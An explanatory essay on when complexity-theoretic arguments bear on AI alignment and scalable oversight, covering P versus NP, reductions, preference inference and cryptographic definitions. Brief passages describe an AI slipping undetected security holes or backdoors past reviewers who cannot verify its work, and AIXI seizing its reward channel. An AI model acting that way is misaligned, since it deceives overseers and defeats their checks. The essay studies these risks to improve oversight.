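# When complexity-theoretic arguments do and do not apply to alignment questions

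## What complexity theory measures and what overseeing an AI requires

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources computers need to solve problems. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what their developers and users intend. People who write about alignment often argue from complexity theory. Some argue that humans will be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves because checking a solution is easier than finding one. Others argue that nobody can ever verify that an AI system is safe because the question is undecidable. Such arguments are sometimes sound. When they fail, it is often because the theorem applies to a precisely stated mathematical problem, and nobody has stated the task at issue, such as judging whether advice is good, in that form.

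### Problems, instances and running time

A computational problem is a set of possible inputs with a defined correct output for each. For example, "Given two whole numbers, what is their product?" is a computational problem, and one particular input, such as the pair 12 and 31, is an instance of it. "Is this essay good?" becomes a computational problem only once someone has settled which answer is correct for every possible essay. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and it solves a problem if it produces the correct output on every instance.

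Complexity theorists study how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input, n. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson compares multiplying with factoring. The method taught in school multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The best method known when he wrote for finding the prime factors of an n-digit number takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, which grows far faster than n².

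An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Theorists call such algorithms efficient and call exponential-time algorithms, such as those that take 2ⁿ steps, inefficient. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes n² steps finishes an input of size 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 40 trillion years.

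Treating polynomial time as efficient and exponential time as inefficient is a convention, and Aaronson concedes that it has odd consequences: an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Theorists keep the convention partly because it hardly depends on the type of computer or how the input is written down, and partly because it has often matched practical experience. It fits less well when a person does the steps. If n is the number of lines in a million-line program, n² is a trillion steps, which a computer can do quickly but would take a human reviewer many lifetimes.

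### P, NP, co-NP and PSPACE

Most of the theory deals with yes-or-no problems and sorts them into classes by the resources they need. One small formula is enough to illustrate the four classes that matter here. It has three variables, each of which is either true or false:

> (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is checking whether a formula is true given a value for each variable, which takes a single pass through the formula.

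The satisfiability problem is to decide, without being given the values, whether any choice of them makes a formula true. For the formula above the answer is yes, because it is true when x is true, y is false and z is true. Those three values form a certificate, a short proof of the yes-answer that anyone can check in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers all have such certificates. Finding a certificate may be much harder than checking it. Three variables allow only eight combinations of values, but a hundred variables allow 2¹⁰⁰. NP does not stand for "not polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem in polynomial time doesn't need the certificate.

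In co-NP problems, the no-answers have certificates. An example is the question whether a formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that every choice of values fails. One choice that works proves that the answer is no. Now suppose someone adds two more clauses to the formula, (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or z), which exclude its only two solutions. The formula is now unsatisfiable, so the answer is yes, and the obvious way to prove it is to check all eight combinations of values. With a hundred variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to check. Nobody knows a form of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists believe that there isn't one.

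PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The standard example adds quantifiers to a formula and asks whether there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes the original three-clause formula true. This can be read as a game in which the first player picks x, an opponent picks y, the first player picks z, and the first player wins if the formula is true. If the first player sets x to true, the opponent sets y to true, and then one clause is true only if z is true and another only if z is false. If the first player sets x to false, the opponent sets y to false, and the first clause is already false. The opponent can always win, so the quantified statement is false, even though the formula without quantifiers is satisfiable.

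A winning strategy in such a game needs a reply to every move the opponent might make, so writing it out as a certificate can take exponentially many lines. Memory is less of an obstacle, because a computer can play through the possible games one at a time, storing only the current line of play and reusing the same space for the next. This game is also why theorists are interested in debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge.

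P is contained in NP and co-NP, and both are contained in PSPACE. No one has proved even that P and PSPACE differ.

### Reductions, undecidability and oracles

Complexity theorists rarely prove that a problem is hard in isolation. Instead, they compare problems using reductions. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Someone who instead wants 300 users of whom no two are friends can build a new network that links exactly the pairs who are not friends in the old one, then run any program that finds groups of mutual friends on it. In general, problem A reduces to problem B if a polynomial-time translation turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. B is then at least as hard as A, apart from the time the translation takes.

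A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Satisfiability and the search for mutual friends are both NP-complete. Gasarch mentions on the blog Computational Complexity that deciding whether a player can reach a given level in Super Mario Brothers is NP-complete too. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for all. The quantified-formula game is complete for PSPACE in the same sense.

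To show that an oversight task is hard, one has to translate a problem already known to be hard into that task. It is easy to get the direction of this reduction backwards and encode the task as an NP-complete problem instead. That proves little, because easy tasks such as sorting a list can also be encoded as satisfiability problems.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm solves it, however long it runs. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether a given formal system proves it. Aaronson recounts that Kurt Gödel, in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, asked instead whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem is decidable, since a computer can try every string of up to n symbols, but for n = 1000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended. The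 remaining question is how quickly the problem can be solved, which is in essence the question of P versus NP.

The last term, "oracle", means an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed kind in a single step, and whose workings no algorithm can inspect. In oversight research, it usually stands for human judgement.

### Families of instances and single ones

Hardness theorems apply to infinite families of instances, not to single instances. For example, the network of Facebook friendships at noon yesterday either contained 300 people who were all friends with each other or it did not, so one of two short programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right answer instantly. We may not know which one, but a program's running time does not include the effort of finding the program. The same is true of any finite collection of instances, because a program could contain a table of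 all the answers. No particular AI system can therefore be "NP-hard to verify", but a theorem can show that no efficient algorithm correctly verifies every system in some infinite family.

Most hardness theorems are also about the worst case, the hardest instances of each size. If P ≠ NP, then every fast algorithm for satisfiability fails on some formulas. Those formulas may look nothing like the ones that arise in practice, and engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables. As Fortnow puts it, P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers and neural networks work fine "on the problems we actually care about". Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical instances, and nobody has proved from P ≠ NP alone that such problems exist.

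A central belief in complexity theory can turn out to be false without affecting any problem that people need to solve. For decades, many researchers relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, even with only three variables per clause. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it by finding a faster algorithm. Stefan Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from the paper's parameters that the algorithm attaining the main bound is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in practical solvers.

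### Where P versus NP stands

The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It remained open as of 5 December 2026. Nearly all complexity theorists expect the answer to be no, and Aaronson put his confidence in that answer at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They disagree about how close a proof is. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". A week earlier, Aaronson had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof was "not far". In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about computations built from additions and multiplications. But Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this result provides no technique for separating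 P from NP.

An alignment argument that starts from P ≠ NP therefore rests on a conjecture, though a very well supported one, and this is probably its smallest problem. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow distinguishes the formal conjecture from the looser idea that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently verify. Whether one is true doesn't determine whether the other is. For example, P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026) that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. Arguments about overseeing AI generally depend on the looser idea, which a proof about the formal classes would not establish.

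### Alignment and scalable oversight

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them. The system produces an answer, a person (or a program trained to imitate people's verdicts) scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People still judge the system's work after training, such as when a programmer accepts a code change or a manager approves a plan. In both cases, human judgement shapes what the system does, so errors in that judgement make the oversight less reliable.

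Human supervision of an AI system works tolerably when the supervisor could have done the work, or can at least recognise good work on sight. Suppose an AI system writes a 50,000-line program with a security hole that no reviewer would find. The reviewers approve it, and training then favours programs that look secure to reviewers, whether or not they are. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone, though a system that did intend to would have many opportunities. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that humans cannot judge unaided. Supervisors must reward or approve work they could not have done, and do so reliably enough that training moves the system towards the intended behaviour. Researchers have proposed splitting the work into pieces small enough to judge, using other AI systems as critics, and staging debates.

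Work that is beyond a person's ability can sometimes still be checked. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In a dialogue on Computational Complexity, loosely based on a dinner conversation, Fortnow and Gasarch both admit that they have not read it. They don't have to, because the checking program is simple enough to trust and can handle a proof of that length. Suppose instead that a city asks an AI system for a housing policy. No program can verify that the proposal is wise, and the officials who must approve it may understand housing less well than the system does. Much of the difficulty of scalable oversight comes from tasks like this one.

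Complexity theory is attractive here because theorists have studied interactive proofs since the 1980s. In these proofs, a weak but trusted party questions a strong but untrusted one, which closely resembles a human overseeing a capable AI.

### Questions to put to a complexity argument

When someone draws a conclusion about alignment from complexity theory, four questions will usually locate the weak point.

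1. Is there a computational problem? Whoever makes the argument should be able to state what the inputs are and which output is correct for each. "Check whether the AI is aligned" specifies neither.

2. Is it faithful? A computational problem offered as a stand-in for an informal task is a formal version of that task. It is faithful if solving it would also settle the task. This takes human judgement even in mathematics. Szeider read the formal statement that Lean had checked for the new satisfiability algorithm and found that it did express the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. With "is this plan safe?" there is far more room for the formal version and the task to differ.

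3. Which instances does the theorem cover? If it is a worst-case hardness theorem, it leaves open whether the systems that people actually build are among the hard cases. It also leaves open whether developers could avoid the hard cases by building systems that are easier to check.

4. What does it assume about the AI, the judge and the training? Theorists may prove a result for an AI with unlimited computing power, a judge who never makes a mistake, or players who always choose the best move. A trained neural network plays whatever strategy its training happened to find, and a human judge gets tired and can be misled.

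## First check: could unlimited computing power solve the task?

A task can be hard because it takes too much computing, or because nobody knows what to compute. Complexity theory is very useful for studying the first kind of difficulty but doesn't help with the second.

Counting how many choices of values make a formula true is hard because it can take so much computation. The three-variable formula from the previous section has two such choices, which a computer can find by trying all eight combinations and counting the ones that make the formula true. With a hundred variables, the same method would take trillions of years. But the method is fully specified. A programmer could write it in ten lines, and a faster computer would finish sooner.

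Suppose a shopper wants the refrigerator that is best by her own long-term values. The shop stocks only 40 models, so there is almost nothing to search. But she doesn't have the code to score a refrigerator by those values, and a faster computer wouldn't provide that code.

### The refrigerator exchange

The refrigerator example comes from a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) tried to trace most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to a single belief. By his account, Christiano thinks that verifying solutions is generally easy, so people can hand alignment research to AI systems and check the results. Wentworth thinks that buyers routinely miss flaws even in keyboards and desk chairs because they don't know what to look for. Some commenters objected that this misdescribes Christiano,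 who claims only that checking is usually easier than doing.

Readers then asked Wentworth whether he still believed that P differs from NP, and whether he expected advanced AI to solve problems outside NP. He answered that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gave choosing a refrigerator as his first example. To put that choice in NP, he reasoned, he would have to write down a Boolean circuit, a network of logical operations, that some input could satisfy exactly when a given refrigerator was the best one for him. He had no idea how to write one. A mathematical proof from an AI that this refrigerator was the best wouldn't help either, because the proof would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell correct assumptions from incorrect ones.

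Another commenter replied that much of the difficulty came from using the word "problem" in two senses, and suggested writing "problem_C" for a computational problem in the theorists' sense. Counting satisfying assignments is a problem_C. Theorists believe that it lies outside NP and that its answers are hard to verify, yet it has a short, slow algorithm that is easy to understand. By contrast, the commenter could not describe any computation for choosing a refrigerator. If someone wrote down an easily computed function that scored each refrigerator, the problem would be in P, because a program could score every model and pick the highest.

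The reply is right, and its last step shows why the label matters. The refrigerator problem would become easy once someone stated it precisely, whereas a problem that needs too much computing would stay hard. The refrigerator problem is hard only because the function is missing, so it can't be placed anywhere between P and PSPACE. Wentworth's practical conclusion still holds, because he still cannot verify the choice. But someone who took "outside NP" literally would look for the wrong remedy, such as interactive proofs. These let a weak verifier check claims well beyond NP, but they wouldn't help the shopper, because they also require a claim with a defined truth value.

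### Chess from 1836 to 1950

Chess once looked like the refrigerator kind of task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, tells its history in *Unbounded analysis*, an essay about studying programs that would need impossibly large amounts of computing power.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that supposedly played chess by clockwork, must contain a human operator. Part of his case was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. But "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and the opponent's choices would disrupt any fixed sequence the gears followed.

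Yudkowsky considers this amazingly sophisticated for its time, since Poe had put his finger on what makes chess expensive to compute, the explosion in the number of possible continuations. It is also entirely wrong. In 1950 Claude Shannon published the first paper on computer chess, and it contained a method for playing perfectly. The machine doesn't have to know which move comes next, because it can consider all of them:

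1. Generate every legal sequence of moves from the current position to the end of the game. There are finitely many, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw.
2. Mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss.
3. Work backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a loss for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and otherwise a draw.
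4. Play a move that leads to the best available result.

No real computer could finish step 1. Shannon then described methods that real machines could use, such as searching a smaller tree of moves and judging the positions at its ends by counting pieces. It took another 47 years, and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the result, before Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. During those 47 years the obstacle was the amount of computation required. In 1836, however, Poe had no description of what a chess machine's gears should do, so a million times as many gears would have brought him no closer to building one.

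### How to run the check

Anyone can test an oversight task the same way, by imagining a computer that finishes any number of steps instantly and trying to write a program that would do the task on it.

1. State the input, meaning everything that the program receives.
2. Write the program in rough pseudocode. It may try every string of a billion characters, or simulate every atom in a city if the input describes the city.
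3. Look for functions that have a name but no content, such as "harm(plan)" or "best_for(user, option)". Write those as well, or concede that nobody knows how.
4. Ask whether the input settles the output. If two situations would give the program the same input but have different right answers, it needs more information, however fast it runs.

If the program is complete, the remaining difficulty is computational, and complexity theorems may apply. If the program calls a function that nobody can write, the difficulty is not one of complexity, so neither a hardness theorem nor a theorem about easy verification is evidence about whether the task can be solved.

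Step 3 is where people fool themselves. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who believes that a chess program should evaluate the ideal goodness of each move. The programmer writes code to read the opponent's moves and display the board, using random numbers as placeholders for goodness. Only on reaching the goodness module does the programmer discover that there is nothing to put in it. A paper that used a Greek letter for ideal goodness would have looked rigorous despite this gap. Yudkowsky calls such a symbol a residual term when it stands for the confusing part of a problem and nobody can calculate it. Arguments about oversight can easily include one, such as a function U for what the user really wants.

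A complete program is useful even if nobody can run it, because people can find its flaws. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's specification of an agent that uses unlimited computing power to maximise a reward signal. Critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel. Because Hutter had specified the agent completely, nobody could answer the criticism by saying they had meant a different design.

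Undecidable problems pass this check if "any number of steps" includes infinitely many. For example, whether a given program ever halts is a precise question, and a computer that could complete infinitely many steps could answer it by running the program. The check therefore gives no grounds for dismissing an argument from undecidability.

The shopper also needs some reason to believe that her program is the right one. It is not enough that a correct program exists, since among 40 programs that each print a different model number, one must print the best refrigerator's.

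Failing the check also doesn't mean that AI systems will do the task badly. Nobody can write out the rule that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, even for an infinitely fast computer, but neural networks learned to separate them years ago. They learned from labelled examples, which people could provide because they can recognize both animals. The shopper would find it harder to label refrigerators, because she may own one for ten years and still not know whether another would have served her values better.

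### When the input does not settle the answer

Some of Wentworth's other examples fail at step 4 instead. In one, 100 workers build an expensive product that works only if all of them do their part correctly, and it fails after launch. The worker who built the backup yellow connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether the connector was at fault, and finding out would be a large project. In another, someone reads a paper about which protein mediates inflammation after skull surgery. A program could look for signs of statistical trickery or clumsily invented data, but one paper does not contain enough information to show whether its result is basically correct.

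In both cases it is reasonably clear what a right answer would be. The connector either worked or it didn't. Both cases lack evidence, and the remedy is inspection, testing or a repeat of the experiment.

Wentworth's example of outsourced software combines several kinds of difficulty. A contractor sends back a large piece of C code, and the client wants to know whether it does what the client wanted and whether it has security holes. Once there is a specification, formal verification tools can prove that the code meets it, and their running time becomes a real concern. But Wentworth says that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code, even for a client who knows what to ask for, and that a security expert would distrust the assumptions behind the proof. So when an overseer complains that an AI system's work is "too complex to verify", the problem may be running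 time, missing evidence or a missing definition, and complexity theory can help only with running time.

### Why watching people does not supply the missing function

A program might try to fill in the refrigerator function by observing the shopper. Inverse reinforcement learning methods do this by inferring a reward function, a numerical score for what an agent wants, from the agent's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward function of people who make mistakes.

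The setup assumes an observer that knows the environment perfectly. The observer also knows the person's policy π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation, so further watching would teach it nothing. The setup splits the person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer has to find the pair that produced the behaviour, and all it knows about the pair is that p(R) = π.

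That is almost no constraint, because every reward function is compatible with a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no preferences.

The usual cure for this sort of ambiguity is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so they are already granting the observer more than any real computer could do. It doesn't help, because three absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

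- The person wants nothing (R is zero everywhere) and follows π regardless.
- The person wants only to do whatever π prescribes, with a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations is little more than a description of π, and every explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce π. A sensible account, which separates the person's goals from their biases, should be longer. Reversing both its planner and its goals also gives another explanation of about the same complexity. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the opposite goals, pursued by a planner that gets everything backwards, explain the person's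 behaviour equally well.

A shopper who always buys the cheapest refrigerator may care about money and choose well. She may instead want a refrigerator that lasts, but underestimate the cost of repairs every time. She may even want to waste money and consistently fail to do so. All three explanations predict the same purchases in every shop. This ambiguity matters because an assistant that can't tell what someone wants may serve them very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann take a theorem from Everitt and colleagues which shows that, if the reward function could be anything, then for every policy an assistant might follow, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result.

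The part about simplicity is less secure than the rest because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann make their argument for "reasonable" languages without being able to define them. The result also covers only behaviour. A brain scan would add evidence about how the shopper chooses, but someone would still have to decide which processes in her brain count as goals and which as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, which suggests they share assumptions about goals and mistakes. Programmers could build in such assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, but they have to come from people because neither observation nor computing power produces them.

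### Defining the answer as what the person would conclude

One could still try to write the program by defining the best refrigerator as the one the shopper would choose if she thought about it for long enough. An infinitely fast computer could simulate her atom by atom, give the simulated shopper all the relevant facts and a thousand years to consider them, and print her choice.

Wentworth had partly anticipated this. He wrote that he would have no idea how to write the circuit even if it could include a quantum-level simulation of himself, because neither his stated values nor his revealed preferences (what his choices imply he wants) are identical to his long-term values. A perfect simulation would show everything he would say and do. If his long-term values are neither of those, someone still has to specify which output of the simulation to read.

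A defender of the proposal can reply that a person's long-term values are simply what they would state after enough reflection, which the thousand years provide. This does define a computational problem, because "Simulate this person for a thousand years under these conditions and print the answer to this question" is a complete program, given a detailed enough scan. But somebody had to choose the thousand years, which facts the simulated person learns and in what order, who keeps them company, and how the final question is worded. Other choices might produce a different refrigerator, and more computing would not reveal which choices were correct.

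People disagree about how much such choices matter. In the same thread, one commenter wondered how similar the resulting universes would be if someone froze his preferences at different moments of a single day and maximised each version. Another was confident that they would look much the same. The task passes the first check if the shopper accepts one procedure for reflection as the definition of what is best for her, though that definition may not capture what she means by "best". If she doesn't accept one, the program would be solving a different problem from the one she has in mind.

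### Human judgement as a component

Another way to complete the program is to let it query a person outside it. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) built a complexity theory on this idea for tasks that computers could not yet do alone. They call the combined system a human-assisted Turing machine and measure a task's complexity in two parts, the work the machine does and the work the person does.

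Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* summarises four versions of the person in this model. In the simplest, the person answers certain kinds of yes-or-no question in constant time. In the second, the time depends on the length of the question. In the third, the person gives the correct answer with some probability, and in the fourth, the person does better when paid more.

The theory can produce results about tasks that nobody knows how to program. Suppose the person has to keep up their side of a conversation n sentences long. They read each sentence once if they remember what came before, but otherwise the machine has to send the whole conversation again at every turn, and they read 1 + 2 + ... + n sentences, which is about n²/2. For a conversation of 1,000 sentences, that is about half a million. Human attention is scarce in oversight, so it is useful to have a theory that measures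 how much of it a task requires.

But every version of the model assumes that the questions have correct answers. A person can be right with probability 0.9 only if the correct answer doesn't depend on their reply. This assumption is harmless when human opinion is the standard, as when people label photographs. It matters for a question such as "is this plan safe?", where the model assumes both that a defined answer exists and that people find it at a known rate. Yampolskiy notes that AI problems tend to be ambiguous about which answers are acceptable, and offers as one option an oracle that returns the average decision of all human minds. Such an oracle would define an answer, but that answer could be wrong, because a plan's safety doesn't depend on what people think of it on average.

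### A proof and a judgement of quality

Two results from 2026 show how differently AI systems can perform on the two kinds of task. One is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. On an infinitely fast computer, a very short program could find such a proof by going through all possible Lean files in order of length, running the checker on each, and stopping at the first that proves the statement. Alpöge and Claude needed a far cleverer method and months of work, but a computer could check whether they had succeeded.

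Other people could check the proof almost as quickly. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) how he put all 175,187 files through four machine checks at the University of Waterloo. He compiled them, listed the axioms the theorems depend on, replayed every file through Lean's kernel (the core program that accepts or rejects each step), and ran a second, independently written kernel. By 21 November, the day after the release, all four checks had finished without errors. The Lean community certified the proof the same day and expressed "full confidence" in it in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

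People still had to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but for that they had to read only a short statement and its definitions, not 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) matches the community's checks to four questions, including this one, that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the certification was complete. Computers can do most of the work on the other three, which are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

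Torres points out that the checks don't explain the proof. No program can certify that an explanation has made a reader understand. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems, but the central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove.

Suppose instead that a funder asks an AI system which of two AI safety proposals is better. Unlimited computing power would not be enough to solve this task, because the proposals don't contain the facts about the world that determine how well each would work. Even with a perfect simulation of both futures, a programmer would still have to specify how to judge which one turned out better and how to compare a likely small gain with an unlikely large one.

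The difference affects training as well as oversight. A checker can grade millions of attempted proofs without human help, and developers can use every grade to train a system. People, or programs trained to imitate them, have to grade safety proposals, and no checker can settle a disagreement between experts.

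## Second check: does the formal version keep what mattered?

The second check is whether the formal task is faithful to the original, meaning that solving it would also settle the original. This check is needed because anyone can get a task past the first check by swapping it for a different one. For example, no one can write a program that decides whether an essay is good, but a program can count its spelling mistakes. Theorems about counting spelling mistakes are true whether or not spelling has much to do with quality. Nobody can prove that the formal task is faithful, because the original is informal, but people can argue about it in an orderly way, and philosophers and cryptographers have experience doing this.

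### Carnap's criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication". The first step, clarification, settles informally which use of the concept is at issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes four criteria for the new concept. It should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (it should help people state general laws or prove theorems) and simple, though simplicity counts only once the other three are satisfied.

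One of Carnap's examples was "fish", an everyday word that once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them. It was less similar to the everyday concept but much more fruitful, because zoologists could state many more general truths about the animals that remained.

That trade is riskier in arguments about oversight, because someone who proves a theorem about a redefined "safe" usually wants to draw a conclusion about safety in the old sense. Complexity theorists can't work without exact definitions, and they tend to publish the ones that lead to theorems, so their definitions often fail on similarity but rarely on exactness or fruitfulness.

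### Five working questions

Similarity is easier to judge through narrower questions. Suppose a bank has an AI system rewrite its payment software, and a reviewer must decide whether the new code contains a backdoor, a hidden function that lets someone move money without permission. A theorist proposes a formal version of the problem, which asks whether the old and new programs produce the same output on every input.

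1. Are the inputs things the overseer really has? The bank has both programs, so this version passes. A version that required a complete specification of correct payment software would probably fail.

2. Is the correct output what the overseer wanted? If the rewrite fixes a rounding error, the programs differ and the answer is "no", although there is no backdoor. If the old program had a backdoor and the new one keeps it, the answer is "yes".

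3. Are "for all" and "there exists" in the right places? For every backdoor there exists a test that exposes it, namely the one that triggers it. That doesn't help a reviewer who has to choose the tests without knowing which backdoor to look for. The reviewer needs one manageable set of tests that works for all backdoors, which is a much stronger requirement.

4. Is the adversary as strong as the real one? A model in which faults are random slips underrates an AI system that knows how the reviewer tests code. A model in which the author has unlimited computing power may rule out reviews that would work against any system people can build.

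5. Would a solution to the formal problem change what anyone does? With a fast way to compare programs, the bank could check rewrites that are supposed to change nothing, such as a translation into a newer programming language. It would learn little about an update that adds features.

A formal version can differ from the real task and still support the conclusion, provided it differs in the right direction. A theorem showing that an oversight method works is not weakened by assuming an adversary stronger than any real one. Likewise, a theorem showing that oversight is hard is not weakened by covering only a special case of the real task, because any method that handled the whole task would handle the special case too.

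Researchers who prove hardness results often rely on this second point when they say that their model is simplified and reality can only be harder. But a simplified problem isn't always a special case of the original. For example, whole numbers seem simpler than fractions, but deciding whether a given list of linear inequalities has a solution is NP-complete if the solution must be in whole numbers and in P if fractions are also allowed.

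### How cryptographers made "secret" exact

In 1949 Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy, under which an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no information about the original, even if the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power. This is hard to achieve in practice, because the sender and recipient need a secret key as long as the message and can use it only once. It also rules out public-key encryption, in which the recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages, because such an eavesdropper could encrypt every possible message until one matched the intercepted one.

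Cryptographers therefore needed a definition for eavesdroppers with limited computing power. One obvious definition, that no efficient algorithm can recover the message from its encryption, is too weak. A scheme that revealed half of every message could satisfy it. So could a scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way, which is useless when there are few possible messages. If a broker sends either "buy" or "sell", an eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches.

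Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a better definition, semantic security, in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). Roughly, whatever an efficient eavesdropper can work out about a message from its encryption, someone could work out almost as well without it. More precisely, take any way of choosing a message m and any property f(m), such as whether it tells the broker to buy. For every efficient eavesdropper A who sees the encryption E(m), there must be an efficient guesser B who doesn't see it, such that:

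> Pr[A(E(m)) = f(m)] ≤ Pr[B = f(m)] + a negligible amount

Both know the public key and the length of the message. "Negligible" means that the amount shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows. A public-key scheme has to use random numbers to meet this definition, so that the same word encrypts differently each time.

Goldwasser and Micali gave another definition, now usually called indistinguishability. An adversary picks two messages of equal length and receives an encryption of one, selected by a coin toss. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can guess which message was encrypted noticeably more than half the time. Andrew Yao had proposed a definition based on information theory, under which a scheme is secure if seeing the encryption wouldn't help anyone compress the message.

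Sloan's MIT thesis, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986), described these as "three very different formal definitions" and showed that they are essentially equivalent. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, a conference paper by Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), also presented the result. The argument linking Goldwasser and Micali's two definitions is quite short. Anyone who can tell two encrypted messages apart has learned a property of the message, so semantic security implies indistinguishability. For the converse, suppose an eavesdropper who can work out some property of a message from its encryption is given an encryption of a meaningless dummy message instead. If the eavesdropper now does noticeably worse, that difference distinguishes the real message from the dummy. If not, the eavesdropper could have done about as well without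 the encryption.

This agreement is evidence that the definitions are faithful. Each is based on a different idea of secrecy and could have left something out, but they would be unlikely to leave out exactly the same thing by chance. Alonzo Church's and Alan Turing's definitions of "computable" are convincing for the same reason, since they look nothing alike but pick out the same functions.

However, definitions can agree and still share a mistake. These three assume an eavesdropper who only listens. In Goldwasser and Micali's own encryption scheme, anyone can change an encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1, or the reverse, without knowing which it was. An attacker who does this and then learns how the recipient read the altered message also learns the original. Cryptographers later adopted stronger definitions for attackers who can get other messages decrypted. Asking about the adversary's strength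 would have exposed this gap, even though the three definitions agreed.

### Can an AI system check that it has read its rules correctly?

Some developers train AI systems with a constitution, a list of principles that the system uses to criticise and rewrite answers. The principles contain ambiguous words, so it matters whether the system can tell that it has understood them. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) states a version of this question as a computational problem and proves that it is NP-complete.

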